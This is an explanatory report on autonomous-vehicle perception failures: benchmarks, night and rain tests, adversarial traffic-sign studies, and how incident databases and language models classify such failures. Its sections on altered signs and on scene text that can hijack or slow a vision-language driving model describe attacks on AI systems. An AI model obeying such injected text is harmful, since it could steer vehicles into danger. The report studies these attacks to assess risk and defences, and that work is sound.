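No one intended the error, and no part was broken. The driver used a Level 2 system outside its stated limits by not supervising it, so the third question points to 5.1. But the car also followed the wrong line and steered towards a barrier. If the manufacturer offered the feature for motorways with ordinary exits, it failed in conditions it was meant to handle. Either an attentive driver or better lane detection would have prevented the crash.

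The literature doesn't settle who should be blamed. Among the risks that Slattery and colleagues filed under 5.1, the main cause is human in 45%, AI in 23% and mixed or unclear in 32%. Raji and colleagues would ask about the safeguards, especially what the car did after the driver ignored the second chime. Slowing down and stopping is a response to inattention, whereas chiming on at motorway speed relies on a driver who has just shown that he isn't listening. They would also want to see the advertising, because a company that overstates a feature's abilities encourages the trust that counts as the user's mistake under 5.1.

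Under ISO 21448, inattention is foreseeable misuse, and the manufacturer has to plan for it. If the driver had hung a weight on the steering wheel to fool the sensor that checks for hands, the manufacturer could argue that this was feature abuse and outside the standard. But once videos of the trick are common, the abuse is hard to call unforeseeable. For the driver with the phone, the most defensible record lists both 5.1 and 7.3, and a coder who must choose one should state which facts decided it. 5.1 is the better main label if the warnings were early and clear and the car then tried to stop, while 7.3 is better if the first chime came a second before the car reached the barrier.

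### Why one weakness can serve both accident and attack

The procedure works best when the answers are on record, and often they are not. Suppose a car misreads a stop sign that has stickers on it. Somebody may have arranged the stickers to defeat the car's camera, as researchers have done with altered signs in experiments, or a teenager may have put them there for fun, without thinking about automated cars. The teenager also acted deliberately but did not intend the error, so in that case the misreading belongs in 7.3. A photograph of the sign may not show which happened, and neither may the car's logs, which record what the camera captured but not why the stickers were there. Without evidence of an attacker, 7.3 is the safer code, marked "potential".

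The same sign can produce both kinds of event because an attacker can exploit a weakness that already exists. ISO/SAE 21434 defines a weakness as a defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour, and a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit as part of an attack path. *On managing vulnerabilities* points out that MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that maintains a public list of software weaknesses, has an entry for recognition systems that handle adversarial changes to their input badly. Such a system may also misread a sign because of dirt, snow or peeling paint. A safety engineer would describe this as a performance insufficiency with several triggering conditions.

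An attacker changes how often the trigger appears. Weather and wear make signs hard to recognize more or less at random, so engineers can try to estimate how many miles a car will drive before it meets one. An attacker searches for an input that works and can put it at the busiest junction in town. A weakness that would cause an accident once in a hundred million miles could cause several in an afternoon after somebody publishes the method, and engineers could not have predicted this from the earlier mileage record.

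Attacks and capability failures share only some remedies. Training on damaged signs may help the car whether or not someone placed the stickers to fool it, and a map of where stop signs should be gives it a second source in either case. Criminal penalties deter some attackers but don't prevent errors caused by snow. A patch for one pattern of stickers may not help the car read signs with peeling paint, so an engineer who receives an incident coded 2.2 still has to find out whether the same error can happen without an attacker.

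## Controlled tests of perception in bad conditions and under attack

In a controlled test, researchers choose the condition, hold everything else as steady as they can, and compare the result with a run in clear conditions. If a detector finds a parked truck in clear air but misses it once the researchers add fog, they know that the fog caused the miss. Crash investigators can seldom be as certain, because they cannot repeat the crash without the fog.

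Controlled tests of perception range from running software on recorded sensor data to driving production cars at mannequins on a track. Software tests can cover dozens of conditions cheaply but leave out most of the vehicle. Track tests include the whole car but cover few conditions, because each run takes time and money.

### How a corruption benchmark works

A corruption benchmark begins with recorded drives in which people have marked the true position of each car, cyclist and pedestrian. One popular collection, nuScenes, was recorded in Boston and Singapore with six cameras and a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Researchers run a detector on the clean recordings and score it against the labels. They then use a computer to corrupt the recordings, for example by adding fog, and run the same detector again. They can score it against the same labels because the corruption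 doesn't change where the objects were.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MSC-Bench*, applied 16 kinds of damage to nuScenes. Six of them combine a camera fault with a lidar fault. Most come in three severities:

| Damage | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fog (visibility) | 300 m | 150 m | 50 m |
| Snowfall | 5 mm per hour | 35 mm per hour | 70 mm per hour |
| Cameras lost, out of six | 2 | 4 | 5 |
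| Camera and lidar misaligned | 1°, with 20% probability | 2°, with 40% probability | 3°, with 60% probability |

The usual measure of robustness is the share of its clean accuracy that a detector retains:

retained accuracy = (score at level 1 + score at level 2 + score at level 3) ÷ (3 × clean score)

Liu and colleagues average this ratio over all the kinds of damage. Their scores run from 0 to 100 and reward a detector for finding objects and placing them accurately. BEVFusion, a detector that combines cameras and lidar, scored 71.44 on clean data and retained 54.88% of that, so its average score on damaged data was about 39. The same calculation for all six detectors in the test gives:

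| Detector | Clean score | Retained accuracy | Average score on damaged data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is-Fusion | 74.00 | 62.10% | 46.0 |
| SparseFusion | 73.15 | 60.11% | 44.0 |
| CMT | 72.90 | 67.17% | 49.0 |
| BEVFusion | 71.44 | 54.88% | 39.2 |
| TransFusion | 70.84 | 60.12% | 42.6 |
| DeepInteraction | 69.09 | 59.01% | 40.8 |

Is-Fusion has the best score on clean data, but CMT does better on damaged data. The clean scores differ by less than five points, so a buyer who compared only those would miss most of the difference between these products.

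Ratios from different benchmarks are not comparable. *DepthFusion* (2025) reports that its lighter detector scored 73.30 on clean scenes and averaged 68.67 on another collection of damaged scenes, so it retained 94% of its clean score. CMT retained 67%, but the two tests used different damage, and CMT's test included cases in which cameras and lidar fail together. The ratio can also make a weak detector look better than a strong one. A detector that falls from 40 to 32 retains 80%, while one that falls from 70 to 49 retains only 70% and still detects more.

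The average also gives every kind of damage the same weight. Heavy snow counts as much as fog, although a taxi company in Phoenix may never encounter snow. To estimate risk from these scores, an analyst would need to know how many miles cars drive in each condition, which a benchmark does not include.

Researchers settled on this method a few years ago. *Team Samsung-RAL* (2024) describes several benchmarks that use it, including RoboBEV, Robo3D and a set of 27 corruptions for cameras and lidar. Most of the bad weather in these benchmarks is synthetic, but the DENSE collection provides some real data for comparison. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) reports that DENSE holds scenes from over 10,000 km of driving in northern Europe, including fog with visibility between 20 and 100 m, and another 1,500 samples from a fog chamber.

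### Cameras, lidar and both together

Camera-only detectors do especially badly in snow. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports that two of them scored 5.08 and 5.73 out of 100 in synthetic snow. Two lidar-only detectors scored 27.57 and 55.90, and five that fuse data from both sensors scored between 52.73 and 67.12. Camera-only detectors usually score lower in clear weather too, so snow accounts for only part of the gap.

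The ranking is less clear in fog, because fog scatters both laser pulses and the light that reaches a camera. The two camera-only detectors scored 27.89 and 32.76, better than one lidar-only detector (24.49) and worse than the other (43.78). All five fused detectors scored above 53.

Fusing camera and lidar data protects better against camera faults than against lidar faults. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports that fused detectors lose much more accuracy when the lidar data are bad than when the camera images are. Liu and colleagues found that losing cameras or single frames had little effect by itself, while removing some of the lidar's beams seriously degraded performance. Losing cameras and lidar beams together was among the worst cases. An engineer who counts two sensors as independent safeguards is therefore too optimistic if the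 software relies mostly on one of them.

Accuracy also does not always fall steadily as conditions worsen. In the same tests, the detectors were about equally accurate in fog with 300 m and 150 m visibility, but much less accurate at 50 m. A company could use a threshold like this to set the operational design domain, but the car would need a reliable way to measure visibility.

Snow hampers software that maps lanes and kerbs as the car drives, because it covers the road and makes the surface reflect less of the lidar's light. Four such programs scored between 62.5 and 74.3 in clean conditions and between 19 and 24 in snow.

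### Models that plan a path or answer questions

Some newer driving systems replace the separate detector with an end-to-end model, a single network that turns sensor data into a planned path. Detection scores don't apply to a planned path, so researchers measure how far it departs from the path a human drove and how often it would lead to a collision.

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tested whether end-to-end driving models could adapt to bad conditions during use. Snow harmed performance more than fog or excess brightness did. In snow, adaptation recovered 26.0% of the lost path accuracy and reversed 19.9% of the increase in collisions. In severe fog, the figures were 57.6% and only 23.3%. Evidently, a path can move much closer to the human driver's on average and still be wrong when a collision is likely.

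*Safe2Drive* (2026) compared two end-to-end models in 100 simulated scenarios involving roadworks, jaywalkers and road users hidden from view. On stormy nights the camera-only model, SimLingo, more often left its lane or hit roadside structures. LEAD, which also uses lidar and radar, did not show the same rise but failed in other ways in bad weather. The paper concludes that lidar and radar may be necessary in poor visibility, which is plausible, but the models differ in more than their sensors.

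Developers are also trying vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and reply in text. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on pictures with added glare, fog, motion blur or blurred patches on the lens. The models all had roughly 10 billion parameters or fewer, because a model in a car has to answer quickly.

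Damaged pictures hardly changed accuracy on questions from French driving theory tests. Qwen3.5-9B answered 55.8% correctly with clean pictures and between 53.8% and 56.4% with damaged ones. On questions about which objects were present, how many there were and where they were, glare reduced its accuracy from 42.1% to 29.5%. Nvidia's Alpamayo, a model made for driving, fell from 50.0% to 45.1%. DriveFusionQA, another driving model, improved slightly, from 35.3% to 36.4%.

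A model whose score stays stable when pictures are damaged may cope well with bad pictures, or it may barely use them. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) found that people did much worse on driving questions when the pictures were damaged, while most models' scores changed little. Many models did about as well with no picture, perhaps because "going ahead" is the right answer in most driving scenes. So a retained accuracy near 100% is good evidence of robustness only if the model fails without the picture.

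The models' confidence is another weakness. For Qwen, glare widened the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 49.5 to 63.4 percentage points, an increase close to the 12.6-point fall in accuracy. This suggests that the model's confidence barely changed while it made more mistakes. A system that detected its own uncertainty could slow down or ask for help, but this one would probably have driven on. Mammen and colleagues also tried a method that strengthens the relevant parts of the image. It recovered 5.4 of the 12.6 points for Qwen but lowered another model's accuracy in glare by 2.4 points.

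### From a detection score to a moving car

On a road, a steering mistake moves the car, which changes the next picture and may lead to a larger mistake. Tests on recorded drives miss this effect because the next picture is the same whatever the software decides. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) measured how much this matters by applying 72 kinds of damage to recordings and then, where the computer could keep up, to live sensor data from a Volkswagen Passat.

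The team drove the car at 20 km/h along a public street with bends, parked cars and no lane markings. A computer altered the sensor data before it reached the driving software. One driving program steered from camera images alone, while the other used lidar to find obstacles and plan a way around them. The team started with the strongest alteration and weakened it after each failure.

Steering errors on the recordings poorly predicted how the car would drive on the street. A filter that reduced the image to fine detail and edges caused an average steering error of only 0.10 on the recordings, but the car crashed 96% of the way along the route. Artificial raindrops caused an error of 0.80, yet the car finished the route even at the strongest setting. In artificial sun glare, the car repeatedly turned too little and failed about halfway.

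The lidar results had the same mismatch. Randomly thinning the lidar points removed about a quarter of the detections on the recordings but never stopped the car from finishing its route. Evenly spread noise removed only about 6%, but one run with it ended in a collision after a tenth of the route. Lambertenghi and colleagues noticed that the software sometimes stopped detecting parked cars for a few frames. Such gaps barely change an average over thousands of frames, but a planner may steer into a car that goes undetected for half a second.

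These results come from a small research network and a fairly simple lidar system on one street, so the failure rates don't apply to a commercial robotaxi. A human driver who can't see well slows down, and a robotaxi might slow down or stop, but the Passat's speed was fixed. The test therefore shows that later parts of the system can magnify a perception error, but gives little evidence of how well a complete vehicle could compensate for one.

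The team also had to simplify some of the simulated weather, because the more detailed snow simulations took up to about 36 seconds to process a single lidar scan and the limit on the car was 0.2 seconds. When the team retrained the camera program on the damaged images, it still handled real rain, glare and dirt better, without getting worse in normal conditions.

### Production cars in rain and darkness

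AAA, the American motoring organisation, tested driver-assistance features on a closed course in simulated moderate to heavy rain. Michigan Business Network published AAA's announcement as *Rained Out* (2021). Cars with automatic emergency braking approached a stopped vehicle in their lane and hit it in 17% of runs at 25 mph (40 km/h) and 33% at 35 mph (56 km/h). Braking distance roughly doubles between those speeds, so a car that detects the obstacle late is much less likely to stop in time.

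Lane-keeping did worse, with cars leaving their lane in 69% of runs. According to CarPro, none of the systems warned the driver or switched itself off under these conditions, and a dirty windscreen made only a minor difference. The missing warning matters because a Level 2 system depends on the driver knowing when to take over. The percentages combine several cars and date from 2021, so they indicate a problem with that generation of products rather than the current rate.

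In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) drove three 2023 models at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized mannequin crossing the road at night. They varied its clothing, the street lighting and, in some runs, the headlights. The Mazda CX-5 hit the mannequin in 88% of its trials, the Honda CR-V in 84% and the Subaru Forester in 2%.

With no street lighting and the mannequin dressed in black, the Honda did not slow with low beams and slowed by 40% with high beams. The Mazda slowed by 30% with low beams and 68% with high beams. Neither car slowed for a mannequin wearing reflective strips in a pattern that helps human drivers recognise a walking person.

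Kidd and Spivey suggest that the hardware may be insufficient or that the detection software may be too brittle to handle how people appear at night. In the terms used here, the first would be a capability failure and the second a robustness failure. The Honda's response to high beams suggests that lack of light was part of its trouble, but that cannot explain why reflective strips made no difference. The Forester, on sale in 2023, could do the task, so the other two cars' results do not reflect a general limit of the technology.

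The Honda's 84% collision rate on a track isn't the share of pedestrians it would hit at night, because most drivers brake and most pedestrians don't step out at the last moment. Crash records reflect how drivers and pedestrians behave on real roads. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that pedestrian braking systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but have a negligible effect on dark roads, and that most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night. The track test agrees with these records and suggests a likely reason why the systems help so little in the dark.

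IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*, which covers an earlier round of night tests, also found large differences between models. Some cars earned the top rating, while others barely slowed before hitting the dummy. Carmakers have since worked on the problem because the institute's ratings now give more weight to night performance, so newer cars may do better.

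### Altered signs and commercial cars

Many researchers have put stickers or printed posters on road signs to make a recognition model miss the sign or detect one that isn't there. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition, but most later work used academic models.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether such attacks work on cars that people can buy. They reproduced three published attacks meant to hide a sign and tried them on four car models from 2023 and 2024. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph limit signs. The team did not know how the cars' software worked, so they used publicly available AI models to prepare the altered signs, hoping the cars would make the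 same mistakes.

The attacks failed in all three runs for 28 of the 30 combinations of sign, attack, car and model used to prepare the attack. The other two combinations succeeded every time, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks carried over from one model to another. Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car, which still recognised the altered speed-limit signs. That car has a real weakness, but no attack worked on the other three, so the 6.67% average describes none of the four cars well.

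Wang and colleagues found that some cars keep a sign in memory after it is out of view, which may be one reason for the low rate. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. This memory makes a sign hard to hide, because the car needs to detect it only once on the approach.

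The effect can be calculated. Suppose a car has *m* chances to detect and store a sign as it approaches, and an attack succeeds at each with probability *x*. To hide a real sign, the attack must succeed every time:

chance of hiding a real sign = *x*^*m*

To make a false sign appear, it has to succeed only once:

chance of a false sign appearing = 1 − (1 − *x*)^*m*

If *x*, the success rate per image, is 50% and there are five chances, the attacker hides a real sign about 3% of the time but makes a false one appear about 97% of the time. A laboratory that reported only the average success per image would give 50% for both attacks.

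These formulas treat each chance as independent, but they probably aren't, since a sign that fools the camera at 20 m will often fool it at 18 m too. This would make hiding easier than the formula predicts. Memory also can't fully explain the cars' resistance, because the one car without it resisted all the attacks it faced, and the car that lost the stop sign had memory.

The test conditions limit how far the results apply to ordinary roads. The team drove at 5 mph (8 km/h) on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 m, compared with about three seconds at 35 mph. A faster car has fewer chances to detect the sign, so the same attacks might work more often in normal traffic. However, the team recorded whether the sign appeared on the car's display, not whether the car ran it. Someone driving a car with this feature could still read a stop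 sign with stickers on it, but a driverless car has no human driver as a backup.

### Text that misleads a driving model

Vision-language models have a weakness that older sign detectors did not, because they can read any writing in view and may treat it as information about the scene or even as an instruction. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by an average of 26% when 99 such models were tested on SCAM, a benchmark of pictures containing misleading text. Text added by computer had much the same effect as real handwriting. These were general models, so the figure is not an estimate for cars.

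More recently, *CHAI* (2025) studied how text placed in a scene can take over the commands of a robot or vehicle whose model acts on what it reads. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) describes CHAI as showing that scene text can change an agent's actions, and itself examines text that makes a model reason for too long. For a car, a late answer can be as bad as a wrong one, because at 50 km/h the car travels about 14 m every second.

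To fix this, developers need a model that can work out which text applies to it. They cannot make it ignore all text, because it has to obey signs, read roadworks notices and recognise school buses. A human driver knows not to obey an advertisement that reads "Turn left for burgers". A model that obeyed it would have failed even though nobody had attacked it.

### Whether resistance to bad weather carries over to attacks

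Researchers have mostly studied bad conditions and attacks separately. The longer paper on RoboBEV, *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), excludes attacks to focus on natural corruption, which it describes as more widespread. A direct comparison needs the same models, scenes and score for both.

Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RESBev*, provide one. They tested camera-based models that mark where vehicles are on an overhead plan of the street, and measured how well the marked areas overlapped with the true ones. Besides adding weather, they used three standard digital attacks, FGSM, PGD and C&W, which make small changes to the image to spoil the model's output. Dividing their damaged scores by the clean ones gives the share of accuracy retained, here for two kinds of weather and two of the attacks:

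| Model | Fog | Snow | PGD attack | C&W attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiffBEV | 75% | 77% | 72% | 77% |
| BEVFormer | 54% | 60% | 40% | 38% |
| GaussianLSS | 57% | 38% | 18% | 14% |
| SimpleBEV | 31% | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| LSS | 30% | 31% | 28% | 27% |

Performance in bad conditions and performance under attack are somewhat connected. DiffBEV retained the most accuracy in all four conditions, and BEVFormer was well ahead of the rest under both attacks. But GaussianLSS came second in fog and last under both attacks, so a buyer who chose it over LSS for its fog score would have got the model that is easier to attack. LSS scored about equally badly under every kind of damage, so it may have had little accuracy left to lose.

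The attacks in this table are also unlike any on a street, because they assume that the attacker can change the camera image directly, pixel by pixel, and knows the model in detail. Wang and colleagues' work with altered signs suggests that physical attacks often work much less well on systems the attacker doesn't know well. The table therefore measures how fragile the models are, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a real attack is to succeed.

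Training can make a driving system more resistant to both bad conditions and attacks. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that a driving model trained to withstand attacks also planned better paths under six natural corruptions, including snow and frost. Zhuo and colleagues built an add-on that predicts the current scene from the previous moment and uses the prediction to repair damaged data. They trained it on fog, excess brightness, lost frames and two attacks, then tested it on five kinds of damage that were not in its training. LSS scored 33.03 on clean data, and the add-on raised its score from 10.26 to 28.35 in snow and from 8.78 to 30.80 under the C&W attack.

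These gains suggest that bad weather and attacks damage perception in partly similar ways, so developers can treat them as related problems. Developers still have to test for each, since GaussianLSS's result under attack could not have been predicted from its fog score. A repair that works against current attacks also needs retesting once attackers know about it, because they can design new attacks to get around it.

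## What incident databases show about the category

A controlled test can show that fog or an altered sign makes a detector fail, but not how often such failures harm people in ordinary use. Incident databases collect reports of actual harm. Members of the public submit the reports, editors turn them into records, and a language model sorts the records into MIT's categories. Each step affects how many incidents are placed in category 7.3, so the count reflects reporting and labelling as well as the technology.

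### From a news report to a labelled incident

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database by filling in a form with the source's title, authors, date and full text. Under the procedure Atherton and McGregor set out, an editor checks that the report describes a specific event and searches the existing records for company names, places and distinctive phrases. If the event isn't already recorded, the editor creates a new incident, writes a neutral description of about 500 characters, and adds tags for the developer, the operator, the people harmed and the system involved.

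A language model then labels the incident. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the process, which Mylius built and the company Arcola AI now runs for MIT's AI Incident Tracker. In the 2025 version, a program made two separate requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. In the first, the model received the reports, summarised the incident, listed the reported harms and assigned a domain, a subdomain and the three causal labels. In the second, it received only the list of harms and rated their severity in ten categories, including physical harm, property damage and loss of privacy. The program left out the news reports at this step because commentary in them had contributed to wrong ratings.

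Mylius added the severity ratings because MIT's domains describe kinds of risk rather than kinds of harm. A death and a blocked street can both be classified under subdomain 7.3.

The model also writes a short justification for each label, and the tool rates how confident a reader can be in the analysis. For the Cruise car in the wet concrete, a reader could check whether the model assigned 7.3 because the car drove into a closed section of road or only because a headline described the event as a failure. A wrong label can still come with a plausible justification, and the justifications help only if somebody reads them. Mylius estimated from spot checks that about 20% of incidents may have a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. He advised readers to treat trends in the data as illustrative until a fuller study had tested the labels.

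### The June 2026 pilot

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a small study that checked language models' labels against human ones. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately classified 10 incidents from the raw reports, following the same instructions as the tracker's language model and using no outside information. They then discussed their disagreements and settled on consensus labels, which MIT compared with labels from eight models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 (which the tracker was using at the time), Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5; Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview; Kimi K2.5; and GPT 5.2.

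For domains, subdomains and causal labels, the main measure was exact match, the percentage of cases in which two raters chose the same category. Exact match can flatter raters, because two people who guess will sometimes agree. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less. MIT used a weighted kappa for harm severity and for risk level under the EU's AI Act, where the categories run from low to high. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a rating of 1 against 4 counts nine times as much as 2 against 3.

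| Label | Ratings by each reviewer | Agreement between reviewers | Models with the original instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm severity | 100 (10 per incident) | Weighted kappa 0.31 | Several matched or beat the reviewers' agreement |
| EU AI Act risk level | 10 | Weighted kappa 0.56 | Much worse; four models scored below zero |
| Causal labels | 30 (3 per incident) | Used as the baseline for exact match | All eight comfortably above the baseline |
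| Domain | 10 | Used as the baseline for exact match | Most near the baseline; Gemini 3 Flash Preview clearly above |
| Subdomain | 10 | Used as the baseline for exact match | Those below the baseline missed it by about one incident |

On the usual scale, 0.31 counts as "fair" agreement and 0.56 as "moderate". The two reviewers often disagreed about how bad the harm was, even though they had the same reports and instructions. MIT suggests that their different experience, gaps in the reports and the amount of judgement involved all contributed. Matching the reviewers on severity is therefore a low standard for a model.

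MIT tried to fix the poor results on the EU risk levels by improving the instructions. It had Opus 4.6 review the models' reasoning, especially where they had disagreed with the consensus, and propose five clarifications. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on every kind of label. But MIT developed and tested the clarifications on the same 10 incidents, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones. MIT plans to set aside some human-reviewed incidents for later checks.

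The models also differed in consistency. Over three runs on each incident, Opus 4.6 gave the same rating 94% of the time on average, and Haiku 4.5 only 69%. Inconsistent ratings add noise to any count based on them, though consistent ratings can also be wrong.

The human baseline is also easier to reach than it sounds, because it measures how often the reviewers agreed with each other before discussion, whereas the models' scores measure agreement with the reviewers' later consensus. Suppose two reviewers chose the same subdomain for 6 of 10 incidents, then settled the other 4 by adopting each person's answer twice. Each reviewer would match the consensus on 8 incidents. A model that matched it on 6 would equal the baseline but do worse than either reviewer.

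### Why the pilot cannot validate category 7.3

MIT chose one incident from each of the seven domains, then one more from each of the three most common, including domain 7. The sample therefore had only two incidents from domain 7, and either could belong to a subdomain other than 7.3, such as misaligned goals.

Two incidents are too few to tell a good classifier from a bad one. A model that labels incidents in category 7.3 correctly only half the time would get both right in one test out of four, and a model that is right 90% of the time would get at least one wrong in about one test out of five. The pilot gives some evidence that models can apply MIT's scheme about as consistently as people can, but hardly any about how well they label this category.

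Each incident could also have only one label. When a driver ignores a Level 2 car's warnings until it hits a barrier, either 7.3 or 5.1 (overreliance and unsafe use) is a reasonable label. If the reviewers had chosen one and a model the other, MIT would have counted the model's answer as an error. MIT suggests that a future version could score how relevant every category is to each incident. That would suit 7.3 well because so many of its incidents lie near the boundary with another category.

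A proper test would need perhaps 100 incidents that the tracker lists under 7.3. If reviewers accepted 80 of those labels, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points. The test would also need incidents from neighbouring subdomains, to find capability failures that the model had classified there instead.

### A shrinking share

According to MIT, the share of reported incidents attributed to lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation (subdomain 4.3) rose every year. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents.

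It would be easy to read the first trend as progress in reliability. But a category's share can fall because other categories grow, as in this invented example:

| Invented figures | 2021 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driving failures | 40 | 40 |
| Fraud and deepfakes | 10 | 160 |
| Everything else | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 250 |
| Share of driving failures | 40% | 16% |

The number of driving failures hasn't changed, but their share has fallen by more than half. Even if the number had risen to 60 in 2025, their share would have fallen to 22%.

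The real database has grown similarly. In TIME, Booth (2026) reported that incidents rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024 and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. If the total grows by 50% a year, a category with a constant number of incidents loses more than half its share in two years. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) counted 108 new incidents between November 2025 and January 2026 and described impersonation for profit, especially investment scams, as the largest and most repetitive group.

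This growth probably also explains why rankings of the largest category seem to conflict. On the AI Incident Database's page for the MIT taxonomy, 7.3 had the most incidents in July 2026. In the tracker's overview of the full dataset, MIT ranks malicious actors (domain 4) first and domain 7 second, and most of domain 4 is fraud. The database's page covered only 988 labelled incidents, although editors had issued incident numbers up to 1361 by the end of January. If most of the missing incidents are recent, the page underrepresents fraud, and 7.3 may no longer be the largest subdomain.

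Shares for past years may also change without new incidents, because MIT plans to reclassify the whole database using a newer model with revised instructions. Some old incidents will presumably move between categories.

### The database compared with California's collision reports

The number of failures relative to the amount of driving is a better measure than a share. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how close the AI Incident Database comes to providing this measure. They took their approach from epidemiology, where officials have to judge an outbreak from late and incomplete reports. They defined six phases for AI incidents, such as "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion", and tried to identify which phase autonomous vehicles were in.

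The researchers collected 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents from the database, with 565 reports, covering July 2014 to February 2025. They compared the monthly counts with those from the collision reports that companies testing autonomous vehicles in California must file. The highest monthly count was four incidents in the database and 22 collisions in the California reports.

The two records were only weakly correlated, at 0.123 on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. One record therefore accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Slow reporting might have hidden a connection, so the team also compared the records with one shifted by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation was 0.199, at a shift of two months, and none of the results was statistically significant.

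Reports arrived an average of 170 days after the event. A few very late reports must account for much of this average, because the curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted to the delays has a median of about 17 days. Anyone watching the database for early signs of trouble can expect a typical crash to appear within weeks, but the records for the latest months are always incomplete.

The team next assigned a phase to each month, once from the database and once from California's records. The method used the number of events and whether that number was rising. The two phases matched in 15.3% of months, and chance alone would have produced 9.7%:

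kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

This is almost no agreement beyond chance, but part of the mismatch was unavoidable. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, so those months were classed as "no evidenced occurrence". California had at least one collision in every month, so its records could never produce that phase. Even perfect agreement in all the other months would have given a match of only 46%. The low kappa is therefore partly due to minor collisions, such as scraped bumpers, that companies must report but journalists are unlikely to cover. The exact figures are also somewhat uncertain, because the paper gives the overlap as 85 months, while its stated dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span 74.

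Incident database counts can differ greatly from collision records. When Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023, a large fleet left the road, and the company's collisions in California fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Yet the average count in the incident database rose over the following six months, because the suspension brought a surge of news coverage. The rise was not statistically significant, but someone using the count to measure danger would have thought the risk had grown.

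California also requires companies to report how far their test vehicles drive. Between December 2020 and November 2024 the vehicles drove 23.4 million autonomous miles, and the database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. Abraham and colleagues found that this rate fell by 0.023 a month, or about 1.1 incidents per million miles over the four years. That would be a large improvement if it were real, but the p-value was 0.274. A trend at least this steep would appear about 27% of the time even if the true rate had never changed, and researchers usually want that figure to be below 5%.

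Abraham and colleagues take the decline to suggest that more driving, rather than more dangerous driving, explains the number of incidents. Their data fit that explanation but also fit a constant rate. The calculation also divides incidents from several jurisdictions by miles driven only in California, so the 1.67 is not a true rate for any fleet. They compare it with roughly 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers, but warn that the database includes near misses and software anomalies that police would not record.

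The selection of incidents also caused problems. The 75 include one about Waze, a navigation app, during a wildfire, and another about allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its software. No incident received the top severity rating, although Tesla's Autopilot and an Uber test car had been involved in known deaths. The team had substituted a rating of national-security impact for one of severity, and a fatal crash can score low on that scale.

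### What experts can learn from the incident texts

Abraham and colleagues argue that the database is still useful because people who know the industry can read the reports and reach sound conclusions that a statistical model would miss given only the counts. As a demonstration, they used incident texts to reconstruct how driverless cars spread in California. A collision involving Waymo in February 2016 showed that the risk had arrived. A Cruise crash in June 2022 showed that a second company had expanded, and the incident of October 2023 led to Cruise's withdrawal.

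The researchers say that these events marked two of the most important shifts in California's collision record. The match is loose, because the nearest shifts their statistical method found were in December 2021 and August 2023, six months and two months before the Cruise incidents. The test was also not blind, because the researchers read the incidents themselves in the same study that analysed California's records.

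Abraham and colleagues assume that companies avoid making their cars more dangerous. If so, and if a company operates in the same area as before, incidents mainly follow the number of miles driven. The assumption is plausible for most software updates, but it presupposes an answer to a safety regulator's most important question, whether the cars have become more dangerous. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds changes in deployment rather than in the underlying risk. Incident texts can therefore help an expert work out who is driving where when no mileage data is available, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the cars are getting safer.

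For this analysis, the researchers excluded Tesla's incidents because a human was supervising the car in all of them. This follows the SAE levels, which distinguish driver assistance from automated driving. The exclusion also left only a few incidents outside California, all from small test deployments.

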